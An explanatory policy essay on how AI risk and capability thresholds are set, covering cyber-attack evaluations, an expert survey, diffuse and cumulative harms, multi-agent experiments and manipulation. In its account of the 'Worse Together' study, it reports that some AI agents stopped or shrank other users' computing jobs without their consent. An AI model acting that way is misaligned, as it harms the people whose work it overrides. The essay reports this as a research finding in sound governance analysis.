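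Estimates this uncertain can't be used in a strict rule. In the invented example, an estimate ten times too low would put even Model B's rise at 0.39 points, inside the limit. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and think the models are better suited to comparing risks and prioritising defences.

The results also differ in form from the limit in the example, because they give expected damage per year, while the limit concerns the chance of damage above a certain amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the second measure, and that their method handles rare catastrophes poorly. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and did not model how defenders would respond.

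The measures of ability can also go out of date quickly. The best model in the study solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026, when *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considered Cybench for its own cyber threshold, leading models solved about 93%, too many for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

### A common minimum for all companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same modelling approach to the problem that companies define their capability thresholds differently. A company with a weak or vague threshold can put pressure on the others to relax theirs, so the paper proposes minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check.

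Two models from April 2026 illustrate the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the paper's simulated 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as having "High" cyber capability and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Under the proposed minimum, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval was above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent a verdict based on one lucky run, but a single completion would still trigger the threshold, because any success puts the lower end of the specified type of interval above zero. The tests would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), because models get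 further with a larger budget.

The paper also estimates that cybercrime would cause an extra $67.9 billion of damage a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public service. About $50 billion of that would come from phishing and other high-volume crime that requires little skill. A model that never completed the simulated attack would therefore still add about $50 billion, fifty times the $1 billion the paper uses as a reference point.

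If the risk limit were $1 billion, the capability threshold would have to be far below the level at which a model first completes an attack. The paper says its threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, and justifies it by the change from no completed attacks to some. The threshold is therefore based on test results, whereas GovAI proposes deriving it from a risk limit.

The dollar figures are also weak. The paper describes most of the inputs as its own illustrative assumptions. Based on the simulation, it puts Mythos Preview's chance of completing an attack on a large company at 60%, but multiplying its estimates for the separate stages gives 8.4%.

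The calculation is more useful for showing what a company would have to prove about its safeguards. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company that admitted only vetted users would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. An auditor could try to measure that reduction, for instance by checking how often false identities pass the vetting, but the 1.5% target depends on the same uncertain estimates.

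*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not propose a working threshold for biological weapons. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers have nothing to check their estimates against. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can provide information, and are much weaker evidence of whether it would help someone produce and release a weapon.

For AI systems that speed up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold based on the pace of progress, without estimating harm. A model would reach it by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. Four extra months of progress per month for three months add up to a year's worth, the same as Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace for a year. Based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress from November 2025 to the announcement of Mythos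 Preview in April 2026 was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five.

### What experts thought

GovAI and the OECD surveyed experts about thresholds in September and October 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

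| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should draw on models of how harm could occur | 1.05 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

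The experts supported direct use more strongly than indirect use, whereas GovAI prioritizes indirect use. Schuett and colleagues caution that the statement about setting capability thresholds may have been ambiguous. The zero for a strict rule means that the experts overall neither supported nor opposed one.

GovAI considers tests of ability much less uncertain than risk estimates. But the experts agreed about equally that risk thresholds lack reliable estimation methods (1.23) and that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21).

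Opinions also differed by sector on GovAI's central proposal, that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Private-sector respondents, the group closest to the companies that would carry it out, were neutral on average (−0.08), while everyone else averaged 0.70. However, the private sector made up only about a fifth of the sample, and it includes more than AI developers.

The experts strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also opposed an arrangement close to the one Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which companies alone set thresholds now and governments take over later (−1.03).

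A public consultation from July to October 2024 drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. Some doubted that such thresholds were practical, and one wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

The survey is only weak evidence for GovAI's approach. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the original proposal, and the experts answered before most companies had published their safety frameworks. The survey also did not ask whether thresholds are the right tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have implied they are, and some participants questioned that assumption unprompted.

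## Whether thresholds can cover harms spread across society

Safety regulators use "societal risk" to mean the chance that a single event kills many people. The Dutch nuclear formula and the British and Swiss limits on accidents with 1,000 deaths all apply to this kind of risk. People who criticise AI companies for ignoring societal risks usually mean diffuse harms, which no single event causes and which affect many people or come from many uses or developers. Common examples are job loss, discrimination, manipulation and a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

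A diffuse harm can fall within the limits that regulators already use. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users contributes to 100 deaths a year. The average user's annual risk is 0.2 in a million, well within the common limit of 1 in a million. No event kills more than one person, so a limit on large accidents doesn't apply either. A regulator could instead limit the expected number of deaths per year, much as the FAA limits expected casualties per launch. It could also set a limit for the people most at risk. If all 100 deaths occurred among one million vulnerable users, those users would face a risk of 100 in a million. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must already meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

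Koessler and colleagues think their tools can likely be applied to many societal harms beyond threats to public safety and security. They write that regulators and companies should not neglect discrimination, disinformation or societal disruption just because these are harder to measure, although someone would first have to develop suitable metrics. But they think limits on AI companies may be especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and no downstream developer, such as a firm that built a product on the model, can be held accountable instead. They acknowledge that the boundary set by their example rule, which would exclude displaced workers, can be blurry.

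Extending thresholds to harms spread across society raises three separate problems: expressing the harm as a likelihood and a severity, tracing it to a particular model, and deciding whether the developer is the right party to prevent it.

### Expressing the harm as likelihood and severity

Economic losses are the easiest case for thresholds to cover, because even an almost certain loss has a likelihood. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview is estimated to add about $50 billion a year in phishing and other low-skill crime. This harm is spread across many small thefts, but their total can easily be counted against a limit on yearly damage. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a period, so a certain loss counts in full.

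Job losses can also be counted, but it is less clear how many are harms. Some displaced workers quickly find better jobs, and the same automation may make goods cheaper for everyone else. Whoever set a limit on displacement would first have to decide how much of it society should accept in return for those benefits.

Discrimination raises a deeper objection. Suppose lenders use a model to screen 200,000 applicants from a minority group, and it wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 4,000 people, because of their background. That count could serve as a measure of severity, but a threshold of 5,000 would imply that the rejections were acceptable, even though each applicant had a right to equal treatment. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds may draw most strongly on the principle of utility, because they emphasise outcomes and general welfare over processes and individual liberties,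 but add that regulators can take other principles into account when they design a threshold.

Legal scholars have made related objections to the EU's AI Act. Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, written when the Act was still a proposal, contrasts the measurable physical threats covered by EU environmental and health rules with human rights violations, which are hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues cite Karen Yeung (2025) for the view that translating such harms into the terms of risk management still poses significant conceptual and practical challenges. Yeung's paper concerns the Act's rules for high-risk applications, such as recruitment tools, rather than frontier models.

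European standards bodies are developing a risk-management standard that covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standard includes methods for judging whether a set of safeguards achieves "an acceptable level of risk". Companies may find it hard to apply. In December 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported from interviews that many people working on high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Providers generally knew about privacy and discrimination, but those whose systems assess children's reading, for example, often failed to consider the right to education.

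Even a measurable harm may have no useful capability threshold. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability criteria are poorly suited to risks that performance alone does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. A more capable model might discriminate less than a weaker one, so a capability test could rate the more discriminatory model as safer. This is a problem for GovAI's preferred, indirect use of risk limits. A company could still use a limit directly, by measuring how a system treats different groups.

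### Tracing the harm to one model

Some diffuse harms are fairly easy to trace to a particular model. A researcher can test a model for discrimination by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Job losses are much harder to trace, because employers use several models alongside ordinary software and also cut jobs for unrelated reasons.

Harm is hardest to trace to a single model when models can replace one another. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally good at writing scam messages. If any one company withdrew its model, the scammers would switch to another, so under the "but-for" test no single model causes the harm. Yet there would be less fraud if all five were unavailable. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), Meta's framework contained a similar test.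 A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

Other harms grow with the number of people who use a model. Williams and colleagues give the example of damage to users' mental health. If a second company offers an equally risky chatbot to new users, it adds to the total harm even though its model has no new capabilities. Each company is then responsible for a share of the harm and could in principle estimate that share from its own users.

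### Harm that builds up across releases

Suppose a limit allows each new model to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of some harm, compared with the previous model. If a company releases five models in turn and each adds 0.4 points, every release passes, but the total increase is 2 points, four times the limit for a single model.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline "post-AI" if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI. They found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which kind they used. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and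 prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptably high.

The total would grow even faster if the limit allowed each release to increase the existing risk by a fixed percentage. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. They are especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't effectively withdraw them after release.

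Competition can make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, although Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Under such provisions, a company could weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. A single careless release could lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

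A fixed baseline would solve the problem within one company. In the example above, the second model would be 0.8 points above the original baseline and fail. But if five companies each released one model that added 0.4 points compared with a world without AI, all five would pass. Where the harms add up, as they would if each company served different users, the total would again be 2 points.

The companies could share a single limit of 0.5 points, or 0.1 points each if divided equally. They would have to agree on whether a company with more users should get a larger share, and on how much to leave for new entrants. A developer outside the agreement could use up the whole allowance with one open-weight release. *CENTRY* proposes a similar "risk budget" for the components of a single AI system, but dividing one among competitors would require a regulator or a binding agreement. Current estimates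 are also far too uncertain to show whether a company has stayed within 0.1 points.

### Effects that appear only in groups

Adding up the risk from each model can miss harms that arise when AI systems interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested for such harms in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, several people needed a limited resource, such as a computing budget or appointments at a fully booked clinic. The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person. They chose requests that current models could handle individually, so that any difference would reflect coordination rather than ability.

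The separate agents did worse as a group in every setting, even when they could message one another. The table shows results for two of the models in three of the four settings.

| Setting and measure of success | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
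| Software release: value of included fixes, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other models' agents repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent.

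*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides a simpler example. Nine agents each chose between two services or waited. A group could complete all eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number as an input; in others, each received a different one. For two of the models, the rate at which individual agents chose each service was nearly the same in both kinds of group, but the groups' results differed markedly. A test that recorded only how often a single agent chose each service would have missed this difference.

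Neither experiment measured harm to society. The groups were small, and most of the losses were unfinished jobs. The results are better evidence that a company can't infer how a group will behave from tests of one agent. They also make it harder to assign responsibility, because changes to how people deployed the agents fixed much of the problem. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

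### Whether the developer is the right party

Some people compare general-purpose AI to electricity, and argue that AI developers can't foresee or take responsibility for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict which effects count, as tort and criminal law do. To decide which, regulators could consider the type and amount of harm, and whether someone could intervene effectively later.

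By that test, the answer depends on the harm. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications can monitor its own decisions and stop using the system. Unlike a developer, a government can respond to job losses through taxes and retraining. But when a company offers a chatbot directly to the public, there may be no other business between it and a user who is harmed.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for what because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, frontier AI blurs the line between developers, providers and users. For example, a bank's supplier may have adapted another company's model. There is no standard way to list these dependencies or divide responsibility where the systems connect.

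The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is on course to produce technical practices that suit large companies but don't reduce harm enough. It urges policymakers to identify the right places to intervene. Raman and colleagues propose that developers estimate the risk of single catastrophic events. For harms that build up over time, they propose that researchers and civil society assess the severity, regulators decide how much is acceptable, and developers keep their models within those levels. The proposal doesn't explain how one developer could control total harm when many other companies contribute to it.

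### A narrow or a broad list of risks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, defends a narrow list of risks for safety frameworks to cover. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that frameworks are especially valuable for risks that meet four criteria: the model makes the risk meaningfully worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and large-scale, there is a credible path to it, and its effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. The Forum finds an emerging consensus on including weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and says companies can manage other risks through their ordinary policies.

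The strongest reason for this approach is that society may be able to observe a slow harm and respond to it, whereas a company has to prevent a biological attack in advance. A short list also makes it easier to test in detail and agree on standards across countries.

But the criteria don't exclude every diffuse harm. The Frontier Model Forum considers tens of billions of dollars in damage large-scale, and the estimated $50 billion of additional low-skill cybercrime would meet that standard. A gradual loss of trust could also be irreversible. The forum warns of "risk creep", in which small increases in risk from several models add up to a large one. In a separate brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may not account for how the context of use changes a system's impact on society.

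Raman and colleagues instead broadened their scope. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only risks from malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop and changes to the draft EU Code, they added harms that accumulate as organisations adopt AI in important areas of life. Their eight risk categories include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They argue that a narrow focus on future capabilities draws attention away from current harms and reduces companies' accountability for long-term effects.

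Raman and colleagues provide a template and leave regulators and companies to choose the limits. One example covers misinformation whose reach grows by "x%" and whose engagement passes "y%". This shows that a threshold can be written for a diffuse harm, but choosing the missing numbers is the hardest part. They also suggest that crossing such a threshold might lead to restrictions on particular uses rather than a halt to development. That is more proportionate for a harm that depends heavily on where people use a model.

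### Manipulation as a test case

Companies and regulators disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the risks that need special thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework included persuasion as one of its main categories, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It reserved the framework for severe risks that were plausible, measurable, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

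Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September 2025, when it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. OpenAI removed this risk from its own framework but must still assess it under the Code, which it has signed.

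All three problems with diffuse harms apply to manipulation. Researchers can measure how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, but it is much harder to estimate how many such changes would distort an election or cause financial harm. An organised campaign can use several companies' models, and voters also hear from politicians, journalists and friends. A developer is well placed to detect suspicious accounts on its own service, but it can't monitor people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

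Google DeepMind's and the Code's definitions both mainly address deliberate manipulation, and neither clearly covers a chatbot that gradually shifts the views of millions of users without anyone intending it. This harm would be more diffuse than that of a propaganda campaign, and a test of how well a model can persuade people on request might not detect it.
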